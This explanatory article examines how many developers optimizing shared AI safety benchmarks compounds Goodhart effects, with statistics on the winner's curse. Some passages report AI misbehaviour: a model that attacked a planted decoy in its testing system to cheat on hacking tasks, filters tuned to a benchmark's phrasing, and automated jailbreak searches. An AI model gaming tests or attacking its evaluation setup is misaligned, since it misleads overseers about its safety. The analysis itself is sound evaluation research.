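# Why many developers optimizing one benchmark compounds Goodhart effects

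## What is Goodhart's law, and what does it mean for a whole field to share a benchmark?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimize for it. In AI safety, the measure is often a benchmark score, which records how often a model misbehaves on a fixed set of test prompts. The score is a proxy for how safely the model will behave when people use it, which nobody can measure directly. When many developers try to raise their scores on the same benchmark, the field makes many more attempts in total, so luck contributes more to the best scores. Every developer also has the same reason to neglect whatever the benchmark leaves out. Good scores from several companies can then rest on the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

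### How a safety benchmark produces a score

AILuminate, a benchmark from the nonprofit industry consortium MLCommons, is a useful example of a shared benchmark because it grades systems from many developers. Hired suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts meant to draw a dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answer out of a chatbot (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard in equal numbers, including violent crime, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and weapons of mass destruction. Half imitate a user who asks bluntly, and half imitate someone who knows a little about safety filters and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. MLCommons split the prompts at random into two sets of 12,000. Developers can practice on one set, while the other stays secret and is used for the official grade.

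In an official run, software sends each secret prompt to the model and records the reply. A panel of other language models, which MLCommons trained or instructed for the job, then labels each reply as violating or not violating a written standard, and human raters check a small share of the labels. The score is a simple rate:

S = (violating replies ÷ all replies) × 100%

To assign a grade, MLCommons divides this rate by that of a reference system, which it derives from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A system earns "Very Good" at half the reference's rate or less, "Good" above that and up to one and a half times the rate, and "Poor" at three times the rate or more. Only the top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference. It requires a violation rate of 0.1% or lower, or at most 12 bad replies to 12,000 prompts.

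A field shares a benchmark when every developer's systems are tested on the same prompts and graded by the same judge on the same scale. Developers don't have to cooperate or like the test, as long as outsiders use it to compare them. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, for example, lists grades for 15 systems, most of them from 2024. Two of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models earned "Very Good", OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 earned "Good", and the small research model OLMo 7B earned "Poor". In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, compared eight developers on another shared safety benchmark, Stanford's HELM AIR. Their average scores ranged from 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5 to 0.40 for xAI's Grok 4, where 1 is the best possible.

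### Why the score is only a proxy

The goal is safe behavior in real use, and the benchmark score is a proxy for it, a measurable quantity used in its place. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that the typical score is a proxy of a proxy. Designers first turn the idea of safety into a set of scenarios, then turn the model's behavior in those scenarios into a number, losing part of the original idea at each step. By the paper's count, meant as a trend more than an exact measurement, 81% of the benchmarks test only risks that the designers had already defined, and 68% consist of single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with chatbots.

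Another 79% rely mainly on a pass/fail rate, so a crude insult and a workable recipe for nerve gas can count the same. These rates also don't reflect how often users make each kind of request. In a log of real chatbot use consulted by Yu and colleagues, about 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm, while nearly 6% asked for sexual content. AILuminate uses 1,000 prompts for each hazard, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but doesn't measure how often users will get a bad reply.

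AILuminate's largest gap is probably the lack of an expert attacker. Neither of the two users it imitates adapts to the model's replies, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled adversary who did so would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a preliminary study they report, an automated search for better attack prompts raised the success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has a similar result for leading models. Several earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary conditions, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

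A proxy with gaps can still be useful. For example, AILuminate will detect a chatbot that explains bomb-making to anyone who asks, and such a chatbot is unsafe whatever its other qualities. Goodhart's law describes how that usefulness changes once people start optimizing for the score.

### Goodhart's sentence

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money in the economy. Of the several ways to measure that quantity, each country tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure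 is placed upon it ..." In a later account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Most people quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which builds on a 2017 essay by Garrabrant, sorts the reasons into four types and gives a small model of each, using G for the goal and M for the metric.

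### The four types

Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect measurement:

M = G + noise

The noise is random, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but it probably also had good luck, so its true quality will tend to fall short of its score. If true quality varies around the average with variance τ², and the noise has mean zero and variance σ², then a candidate's expected true lead over the average is its measured lead multiplied by τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). When the two variances are equal, half of the winner's measured lead is luck, on average. In safety work, a laboratory that picks the version with the fewest bad replies out of twenty should expect that version to do somewhat worse on new prompts.

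In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider this the easiest type to beat, because a statistician can shrink each score toward the average by that same factor. The correction works only if the statistician knows roughly how quality and noise vary, which is a substantial assumption for new AI models. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes results for errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are more common than extreme quality. Harder selection then stops helping, and in the worst case it lowers the quality of what people select. There is some reason to worry about this in safety benchmarks, because a pass/fail score counts a catastrophic reply the same as a rude one, and the score could greatly misstate the real harm for a few models.

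Extremal Goodhart appears when selection pushes the metric beyond the range in which anyone checked it. The simplest model has a breakpoint a:

G = M + x when M ≤ a, and G = M + y when M > a

Below the breakpoint, the metric is off by a constant x, which people can learn and correct for. Above it, the error is a different number, y, so the old correction no longer works. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was designed for. They also describe a gentler version, M = G + G′, in which the extra term G′ is too small to notice in ordinary cases but grows large in extreme ones. In AI safety, for example, more refusals may well go with more caution among ordinary chatbots, but a chatbot that refuses nearly everything touching on suicide will also turn away a teenager asking for help. This type is hard to deal with because, as Demski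 and Garrabrant point out, mild optimization may give no warning of it.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the score without acting on the goal. In the simplest model, someone sets M to a chosen value and G doesn't change, as when a teacher rewrites the grades. More often, someone changes a third factor X that affects M. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two tests with correlated results and a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skill. Scores may rise, but the results were correlated partly because pupils differed in that skill. Once all of them are well trained in it, a score on one test is less informative about the other. The equivalent for a safety benchmark is a filter that recognizes the typical phrasing of the test prompts and blocks replies to them, but lets through the same request in a user's own words.

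Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with aims of its own. Call the regulator's goal and metric G_R and M_R, and the other agent's G_A and M_A. Then

M_R = G_R + X and M_A = G_A × X

Here X is anything that raises the regulator's metric without serving the regulator's goal. The agent knows how the regulator will choose and acts first, favoring options that combine what the agent wants with a high X. The regulator then picks the high-scoring options, which tend to be high in X, and so picks what the agent wanted. For instance, a company in a hurry to launch could keep whichever version best hides its faults from a test the company knows well. Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide this type by whether the regulator's own incentives prompt the agent to act.

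These types often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant expect them to appear roughly in order of optimization pressure, with regressional effects first, then causal, extremal and finally adversarial ones. A benchmark that has held up under light use could therefore fail in a new way as optimization pressure increases. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of language-model testing, uses the same four types to connect failures in benchmarks with failures in training signals, but does not claim that they all have a single cause.

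The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart at all. Picking basketball players by height will not find the best player, but taller people are still better on average, and height is no worse a guide among the very tall, so the relationship between height and ability has not collapsed. The post accepts the adversarial type as a good category, but calls it extremely broad compared with the others and worth subdividing. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described that type as less clear than the others and in need of more work.

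The objection about height seems right about the wording, since luck in a score does not destroy the link between score and safety. Luck still matters for a shared benchmark because buyers and regulators use scores both to rank models and to judge how safe the winner is. They overestimate the winner's safety whenever luck helped it win.

### Selection and tuning

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest setting, the regulator fixes a threshold and admits whatever scores above it, without changing any of the candidates. This is selection, and it can produce regressional and extremal effects. Causal effects require an intervention, which for an AI developer means tuning a model to raise its score.

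A laboratory selects when it releases the best-scoring of ten finished versions of a model, and tunes when it trains a version on AILuminate's practice prompts. Real development mixes the two. For example, a laboratory may keep the best of ten versions, train ten more from that one, and keep the best again. Each step is selection, but over many rounds the models change in whatever direction the score rewards, much as a dog breed changes through selective breeding.

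After pure selection, new prompts of the same kind give an unbiased estimate of the winning model's performance, because the luck that helped it win does not carry over. After tuning, new prompts will expose a model that memorized the old ones, but not one that learned the general style of the test. AILuminate's practice and official prompts come from the same pool, so training on the practice set could raise the official grade without any cheating. How much users benefit from that gain depends on whether the training taught the model to recognize harmful requests in general or only those written the way MLCommons's suppliers write them.

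MLCommons hides its official prompts. It also keeps the exact makeup of its panel of judges confidential, because a developer who had the judges could use them as a filter and earn a perfect score with an imperfect model. But it does grade systems together with their filters. Mistral Large earned "Fair" by itself and "Good" with moderation of its outputs. That may be a real improvement for anyone who uses the model with the filter on, but the grade alone can't confirm it, since a filter that worked well only on prompts like the benchmark's would have raised the grade just as much.

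### Four parts of one score

The model M = G + noise treats all error as one thing. That is good enough for a single developer, but with several developers it matters whose error it is. Write M for the share of replies that pass, so that higher is better, and split the score of developer i like this:

M_i = G_i + e_i + d_i + c

G_i is the developer's true safety, put on the same scale as the score. The chance error, e_i, differs between runs because of which prompts happened to be in the test and the randomness in a model's replies. It is small on a large benchmark. A model with a true violation rate of 1% will usually score between 0.8% and 1.2% on 12,000 prompts, if the prompts behave like independent draws. On the 1,000 prompts for a single hazard, the range widens to about 0.4% to 1.6%. If the reference system's rate is 1%, chance alone can move the same model from "Fair" to "Very Good".

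The term d_i is error specific to one developer that persists when the test is rerun. One source is a filter that fits the test better than it fits real use. The judge can be another source. Ghosh and colleagues chose a panel of judges partly because a single off-the-shelf judge might favor systems from the company that built it.

The last term, c, has no subscript because it is the same for every developer who takes the test. AILuminate has at least two errors of this kind, and they shift scores in opposite directions. Its designers wanted the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless replies, which makes every system look worse than it is. The test also uses no expert attackers, which makes every system look safer than it would against them. Dividing by the reference system's rate largely removes the effect of the judges' strictness from the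 grades, because the same judges also score the reference. It does not correct for the lack of expert attackers. A shared error like this may leave the ranking of developers unchanged while all their systems are less safe than the scores suggest. MLCommons warns that a good grade means low risk relative to the reference, not freedom from risk.

Averaging the scores of many companies mostly cancels the chance errors. It also mostly cancels the errors specific to each company, provided that those are unrelated. The error common to all of them remains in full, however many companies take part. Ghosh and colleagues report that judging is the largest source of error they have seen in AILuminate, though they say other sources may be substantial too. Since the judges' strictness affects every system, at least part of that error remains after the raw scores are averaged.

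| Part of the score | What many developers do to it | Questions that turn on it |
|---|---|---|
| True safety, G | It rises if developers fix real faults that the test exposes | Do competing developers tune to the same tests, and does the tuning help users? |
| Chance error, e | The best of many scores contains more of it | How much do repeated tries inflate the top scores? Why has heavy reuse of test sets done less damage than theory predicts? |
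| Peculiar error, d | It grows when a developer, or a model, responds to the test on purpose | How far can deliberate gaming go? |
| Common error, c | It stays, whatever the number of developers | Why do errors line up? What happens near the top of the scale? How did other industries fare with one shared test? |

An error can move from one part to another. A trick that raises one company's score is peculiar error while only that company uses it. If its rivals copy the trick, or find it independently because the same test rewards it, the error becomes common and stops cancelling. Under extremal Goodhart, c can also change as scores climb, and it then changes for every developer at about the same time. No single remedy covers all four parts. Fresh prompts deal with chance, hidden prompts and judges limit some of the peculiar error, and only a different kind of test can expose what the shared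 one has left out.

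## Do competing developers really tune to the same safety benchmarks?

On the evidence so far, competing developers only partly tune to the same safety benchmarks. They report results on some of the same public tests, and outsiders run a few others on almost every developer's models. But the largest companies do much of their detailed safety testing on private test sets. Readers also can't tell from a published score whether a company changed its model to do well on the test or only ran it before launch.

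### Which public tests the companies report

The broadest count comes from Stanford HAI, which took one recent model from each of seven developers and checked which benchmark results the developer had published. The developers had published 36 of 63 possible results on nine tests of general capability, such as the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but 5 of 63 on nine tests of safety, fairness and truthfulness. Anthropic published three of those five, OpenAI and Mistral one each, and Google, Meta, DeepSeek and xAI none. Stanford HAI adds that the companies do test for safety internally, but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks.

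That count probably understates the overlap, because the list of nine leaves out several newer tests and companies add results in later documents. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, has scores on three of the nine: WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for weapons; Cybench, a set of hacking exercises; and MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to trick another into saying a codeword. It also has results for AgentHarm, which asks a model to carry out tasks such as fraud and which already appeared in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025).

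The overlap becomes clearer beside two cards from September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two older documents add to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous Claude generation, from June, includes the Virology Capabilities Test. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists part of LAB-Bench among Anthropic's tests of Claude 4 Opus. At least two of the three companies have reported each of these:

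| Public test | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie | Anthropic, xAI |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Skill at solving problems in virology lab work | Anthropic, xAI |
| Parts of LAB-Bench | Skill at biology research tasks | Anthropic, xAI |
| Indirect prompt injection benchmark | Whether instructions hidden in outside content can hijack a model | Anthropic, OpenAI |
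| ExploitGym | Skill at attacking software | Anthropic, OpenAI (in altered form) |
| HealthBench | Quality and safety of answers about health | Anthropic, OpenAI |

Half of these tests measure dangerous abilities, so a high score on them is a warning. A company that wanted to look safe would have no reason to raise its model's virology score, though it might be tempted to understate the model's abilities. Developers can compete for the top safety score only on MASK, the prompt injection benchmark and HealthBench, and Anthropic lists HealthBench under capabilities.

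Developers can also use the same benchmark name for different tests, which makes their scores hard to compare. Anthropic uses ExploitGym to measure hacking skill. OpenAI took some of ExploitGym's hardest problems and planted a decoy target inside the testing system to see whether a model that got stuck would cheat by attacking it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in 55.4% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none.

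To check whether a model refuses harmful requests, companies mostly rely on tests that nobody else can run. xAI uses several thousand of its own prompts in six languages. OpenAI uses its Production Benchmarks, which it builds from difficult real conversations because its models were scoring nearly perfectly on its older tests. Errors in these private tests are specific to each company, so they should partly cancel across the industry. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi asked Anthropic and OpenAI to try their detailed tests on each other's models, since it is often hard to tell whether a single score is good.

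The private tests aren't fully independent, however. xAI built its automated audit on Petri, an open tool from Anthropic. The audit puts a model into scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. xAI also uses a flattery test from Anthropic and MakeMeSay from OpenAI. If Petri misses some kind of misbehavior, xAI's version may well miss it too, and counting the public benchmarks that xAI and Anthropic both report wouldn't reveal the shared gap.

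It is harder to tell whether Chinese developers tune to the same safety benchmarks. The Future of Life Institute found no published tests of chemical or biological risk for DeepSeek's R1 in mid-2025, while Google had published quantitative results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Published results can also be hard to compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checks such reports against STREAM, a reporting standard, and uses Google's Gemini report to show how more information on human experts' performance would help readers interpret a score.

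### Tests that outsiders run on everyone

A developer can feel pressure from a test that it never reports. Stanford's HELM Safety runs the same five public tests on many companies' models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists the results for six developers. On four of the tests, every model scored between 0.92 and 1.00, where 1 is best. These four cover plainly harmful requests, social bias, people's attempts to provoke a bad answer, and the needless refusal of harmless questions. HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing refusals, spread the companies out:

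| Developer | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | 0.92 |
| Meta | 0.66 |
| Google | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| xAI | 0.40 |

HarmBench's requests have been public since 2024, so all six companies on the list could have trained on them. The wide range of scores suggests that some companies didn't tune to the benchmark much, or decided that their models should answer some of the requests. xAI, for instance, trains its models to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law but not those that are merely on sensitive subjects, and a benchmark with a stricter standard would penalize that policy. Scores also vary widely on HELM AIR, where Future of Life Institute figures for system and operational risks run from 0.28 for DeepSeek to 0.98 for OpenAI.

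The narrow range on the other four tests could come from tuning, or from tests that any well-trained chatbot passes. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, an independent comparison of leading models, similarly found that most did well on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, though in Stanford HAI's count only OpenAI had published a score on it. The other developers may have tuned to it quietly, but a simpler explanation is that ordinary refusal training carries over to it. In the same comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on the bias benchmark BBQ, so at least one large developer seems not to have tuned to a well-known public test.

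### Signs that a company trained toward a test

The strongest evidence of tuning would be benchmark prompts, or close copies, in several companies' safety training data. Outsiders can rarely check for this. Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about training data.

Companies do sometimes document tuning to a public benchmark. A correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) states that the company trained Claude Opus 4.5 on both the training questions and the public test questions of ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Anthropic had first written that it used only the training questions. The scores it reported were still a fair check because they came from a separate set of questions that it had not trained on. However, ARC-AGI-1 measures reasoning rather than safety.

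The nearest equivalent in safety involves a private test. OpenAI measures resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards, using attacks that other AI models write. Half of the attacks come from a model that OpenAI kept out of the training process, to check whether the resistance generalizes. The other half apparently come from sources closer to the training data. OpenAI also wrote several of its tests of whether a model respects restrictions only after it had finished training GPT-6 Astra, so it could not have tuned the model to them directly. These precautions suggest that OpenAI takes overfitting to its own tests seriously, but they don't show how it treats public ones.

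Anthropic and xAI both use the honesty test MASK, but their results don't suggest that they are racing to improve their scores. xAI reports that dishonest answers fell from 43% for Grok 4 to 27% for Grok 4.20, and suggests that better instruction-following may be the reason. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. Test results could shape xAI's training, since the company runs safety evaluations throughout development and penalizes bad behavior in purpose-built training environments. Yet Grok 4.20 still complied with 30% of AgentHarm's malicious tasks more than seven months after xAI had published Grok 4's results on that benchmark, which suggests that xAI had not tuned hard to it.

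### Concentration among benchmark authors

One study appears to show that the field relies on very few benchmarks, but it measures something else. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, gave each benchmark in a public registry an influence score:

influence = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

Programmers use GitHub stars to bookmark code. The three researchers then divided each benchmark's influence equally among its authors' institutions. The leading institution held about 31% of the total, the top three nearly half, and the top ten more than 60%. They calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means that one institution has everything. By comparison, the most prolific AI developer had produced about 17% of the models in their data.

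These figures describe whose benchmarks attract attention, not which tests developers run, let alone which ones they tune to. An institution that published thirty unrelated benchmarks could lead the list even if no two companies used the same one. Safety is also a small part of the sample. Of the 134 benchmarks that met the study's conditions, 13 were about fairness or bias and 4 about toxic language.

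The exact degree of concentration is also doubtful. A robustness check in the same study starts from a Gini coefficient of 0.675 rather than 0.89. Another measure, the sum of the squared shares, is 0.042, but an institution with a 31% share would alone contribute 0.31², or about 0.096. The figures may come from different groupings of the data. It is believable that a few institutions lead, but the 0.89 figure is too uncertain to rely on.

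At each step of the study's simulation, a newcomer either publishes a new benchmark, with some small probability, or picks an existing one, favoring popular tests and avoiding overused ones. With no new benchmarks, a single test came to dominate however strongly newcomers avoided overused tests. Once the chance of a new benchmark reached about one in ten thousand per step, concentration collapsed. New safety tests have appeared far more often than that. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites a survey in which 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023 alone. If the simulation is even roughly right, that flow of new tests would help explain why the companies' reported safety tests overlap so little.

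### How competition could pull developers together

Even if developers don't all tune to the same tests now, competition might push them that way. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study when a shared ranking makes rival models alike. In their model, each developer i divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and math. A production function, F_i, turns the investment into a level of ability θ_ik in each capability k. The developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus its costs:

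payoff_i = average over rivals j of [ Σ_k w_k × σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) ] − cost of i's total investment

The weight w_k is how much capability k counts in the ranking, and the weights add up to 1. The function σ turns a lead over a rival into a probability of winning, which is one half for a tie.

If two developers have the same production function, a dollar buys each the same improvement. When their rivals are also in the same position, the best way for one to spend its budget is also best for the other. Raman and colleagues prove that, if returns to investment diminish fast enough, there is an equilibrium in which all such developers invest identically and end up with the same profile of strengths. An equilibrium is a set of choices that no developer would gain by changing alone. The proof doesn't exclude other equilibria, but under a further stability condition, developers with nearly the same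 production functions also end up nearly alike.

Comparative advantage can keep developers apart. In an example from the paper, two developers compete in two categories of equal weight, each unit of investment costs 1/18, and ability equals a productivity factor times the natural logarithm of (1 + investment). Developer A has productivity 1 in the first category and 1/4 in the second, and developer B has the reverse. In equilibrium, A puts one unit into the first category and nothing into the second, while B does the opposite. A little more investment in A's strong category would return

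1/2 × 2/9 × 1/2 = 1/18 per unit,

which only just covers the cost. The three factors are the category's weight, the effect of a small gain on A's chance of winning, and A's remaining productivity after the first unit. In the weak category the return is 1/2 × 2/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, half the cost, so A stays out. If both developers had productivity 1 everywhere, each would instead invest 1.25 units in each category and their profiles would match exactly.

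Developers with different production functions can still build similar models. In another of the paper's examples, two developers spend their money on entirely different inputs but end up with almost perfectly parallel profiles, because the ranking gives most of its weight to the same capability for both.

Raman and colleagues then analyzed ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. After adjusting for each developer's overall strength and each category's difficulty, they found that developers' profiles were about as similar as randomly shuffled ones. Some differences lasted, such as Cohere's strength in creative writing, but developers did catch up where they were weak. For each 10 extra points by which a developer trailed the leader in a category, it improved there by about 4.8 points more in later releases.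 The gap between the best model and the tenth-best fell by 53% from July 2024 to September 2026. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, usage spread across more developers during 2025 and 2026, and the effective number in use grew by a factor of 2.7. Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this.

The eight LM Arena categories they used all concern capability or style, not safety. A safety benchmark also usually compares an AI model with a fixed standard, so a company that has already passed may gain little by getting further ahead of its rivals. That weakens the competitive pressure in the model. But production functions may be more alike in safety than in coding, because companies borrow one another's methods. For example, xAI describes its refusal training as similar in spirit to deliberative alignment, a method published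 by OpenAI researchers. In the model, profiles converge because developers have similar methods and face the same ranking weights. A kind of harm that the ranking ignores has a weight of zero, so developers gain from working on it only if that work also improves something the ranking counts.

### What benchmark builders say about their use

The most direct evidence that competing developers don't tune to the same safety benchmarks comes from people who build such benchmarks. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026, four of whom then worked in industry. Those in industry said that published benchmarks don't inform their companies' safety decisions. They described internal systems that keep changing and draw on users' logs and feedback and on deliberate attempts to make the model fail. One interviewee had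 put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference but didn't know whether any developer had adopted it.

One interview participant also thought that companies often develop and publicize safety benchmarks for public relations, which would give them a motive to tune. A company could want a good score for a press release even if it ignored the benchmark in its own decisions. Participants also raised Goodhart's law without prompting, and three said that benchmarks commonly become useless once "all the models converge on performing very, very well". Tuning would produce that convergence, but so would steady progress or test questions leaking into training data.

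Five interviews are a small basis for a claim about an industry. Li and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks and social media, and warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent. Their interviewees worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and well-being, and had experience building benchmarks, which is different from deciding how to train a leading model. Still, their account fits the system cards, in which developers rely mostly on private tests.

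### How much weight the premise can bear

Developers clearly face some of the same safety tests. Pairs of companies choose to report the same ones, and outsiders apply HELM and AILuminate to models from nearly all the companies. It is much less certain that many developers train their models toward those tests, and the spread of HarmBench scores is evidence that in 2025 they weren't doing so to the same degree. The case that developers tune to the same benchmarks is much stronger for capabilities, since the companies report many of the same capability benchmarks and at least one has documented training on a public benchmark's questions.

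Uncertainty about tuning matters more for some parts of the compounding argument than for others. Repeated tries inflate the best scores only to the extent that developers try again, or choose among versions, in response to a shared test. The error all developers share doesn't depend on tuning, though tuning can make it worse.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's research service note that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk. If regulators settled on particular public safety tests, companies that now ignore those tests would have a strong reason to tune to them.

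## How much do many tries across many laboratories inflate the best scores?

On a small safety test, many tries can inflate the best scores enough that unsafe models pass, even if nobody cheats or trains on the prompts. The same number of tries inflates the best scores much less on a test with thousands of prompts. The inflation is also smaller when the competing models really differ in safety.

A hypothetical safety test has 400 prompts and passes any model that gives at most 12 unsafe answers, or 3%. A model with a true unsafe rate of 5% gives 20 unsafe answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4 if the prompts behave like independent draws. The exact binomial probability that this model passes is 3.55%. That meets the usual standard of keeping the chance of a false pass below 5%, and 12 is the highest cutoff that does, since a cutoff of 13 would raise the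 chance to 6.1%.

### From one score to a best guess

If we ignore, for now, the errors peculiar to one developer and those common to all, a model's score is M = G + e, where G is its true safety and e is chance error. As in the simple model of regressional Goodhart, G has variance τ² across models, and e is normal with mean zero and variance σ². We also assume that G is normal with mean μ and independent of e. Someone who sees only the score wants to know the average true safety of all models with that score, written E[G | M].

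A short derivation shows why a measured lead shrinks by the factor k = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²). Look at what remains of G after subtracting a fraction k of the score's lead over the average:

R = (G − μ) − k(M − μ)

Because e is independent of G, the covariance of G with M is just τ². The covariance of R with M is therefore

τ² − k(τ² + σ²) = 0

When two quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent. The average of R is then zero at every value of M, which gives the shrinkage formula:

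E[G | M] = μ + k(M − μ)

The same formula works for unsafe rates. Suppose the candidates' true rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The chance error on 400 prompts has about the same standard deviation, so k is one half. A model that scores 3% then has an expected true rate of about 4%.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of optimizing a language model against an imperfect automatic grader, proves the formula and extends it to errors that aren't normal, as long as they stay within a small range. It also concludes that if chance error is the only problem, a higher score always means higher expected quality. In the paper's experiments, however, quality eventually fell while the grader's scores kept rising, which the paper attributes mainly to extremal Goodhart.

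A better score reliably indicates higher expected quality only if every score has the same amount of error. Suppose company A reports 2.0% unsafe answers on 400 prompts and company B reports 2.4% on 12,000. With the same population as before, A's expected true rate is about 3.5%. B's score has so little chance error that its expected true rate is about 2.5%, which makes B the better choice despite its worse score. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with ten boxes of coins, nine with very uncertain labels and one with an accurate label reading 50. The highest uncertain label reads 60, but all nine of those boxes hold 45 coins.

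### The winner's curse

The shrinkage formula applies to any score, but people tend to look at the best one. The winner's curse is the expected gap between the score of the selected best candidate and its true quality. It is easiest to calculate when N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal, because the best score then beats the others through luck alone. The gap is σ × E_N, where E_N is the expected largest of N draws from a standard bell curve:

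E_N = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, and the other N − 1 must all fall below it. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the general version for any rank. Evaluating the integral numerically gives these values:

| Tries, N | Expected best error, in standard deviations |
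|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from 10 tries to 1,000 only about doubles the inflation. There is a short proof that growth must be slow. For any positive number t, Jensen's inequality gives

exp(t × E_N) ≤ average of exp(t × largest draw)

The right-hand side can't exceed the sum of the same average over all N draws, which is N × exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives E_N ≤ (ln N)/t + t/2, and choosing t = √(2 ln N) makes this

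E_N ≤ √(2 ln N)

The proof never uses independence, so this ceiling also holds for models that tend to fail on the same prompts.

Adding test items reduces the inflation faster than adding tries increases it. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) studies several models taking the same test. It proves that, for normal errors, the luck in the winner's total grows with the square root of the number of items, so the inflation of the winner's average score falls with that square root. A test about four and a half times as long would cancel the effect of going from 10 tries to 1,000. The paper also proves that, for a broad class of errors, the first quarter of a long test contributes about half of the luck in the winner's total. Luck builds up mostly while the models' scores are close, because further items rarely change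 the winner once one model has a clear lead.

Real differences between candidates can only reduce the inflation, as de la Pena and colleagues also show. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. Measured in standard deviations of the error, the expected disappointment with the chosen option is 0.85 when the three are equally good, 0.54 when the spacing is 1, and 0.21 when it is 2. The chance of choosing the truly best option rises from 33% to 73% and then 92%. Because of a simulation error, the original 2006 paper understated the disappointment at a spacing of 1 as 0.22.

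These results imply that a shared benchmark is least reliable when rival models are nearly equally safe. When the models differ in safety, extra tries also find some that really are better. If true quality and error vary equally, each with standard deviation σ, the top scorer among 10 models scores about 2.2σ above average, of which 1.1σ is real. The top scorer among 1,000 scores about 4.6σ above average, of which 2.3σ is real. The larger search finds a better model but also overstates its quality by more.

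A user can lose in two different ways here, and Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect them in a study of how businesses choose among tested options. They distinguish the winner's score minus its own true value, which they call the selective winner's curse, from the winner's score minus the true value of the best option, the global winner's curse. Regret is the true value lost by not choosing the best option, and it satisfies

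selective curse − global curse = regret

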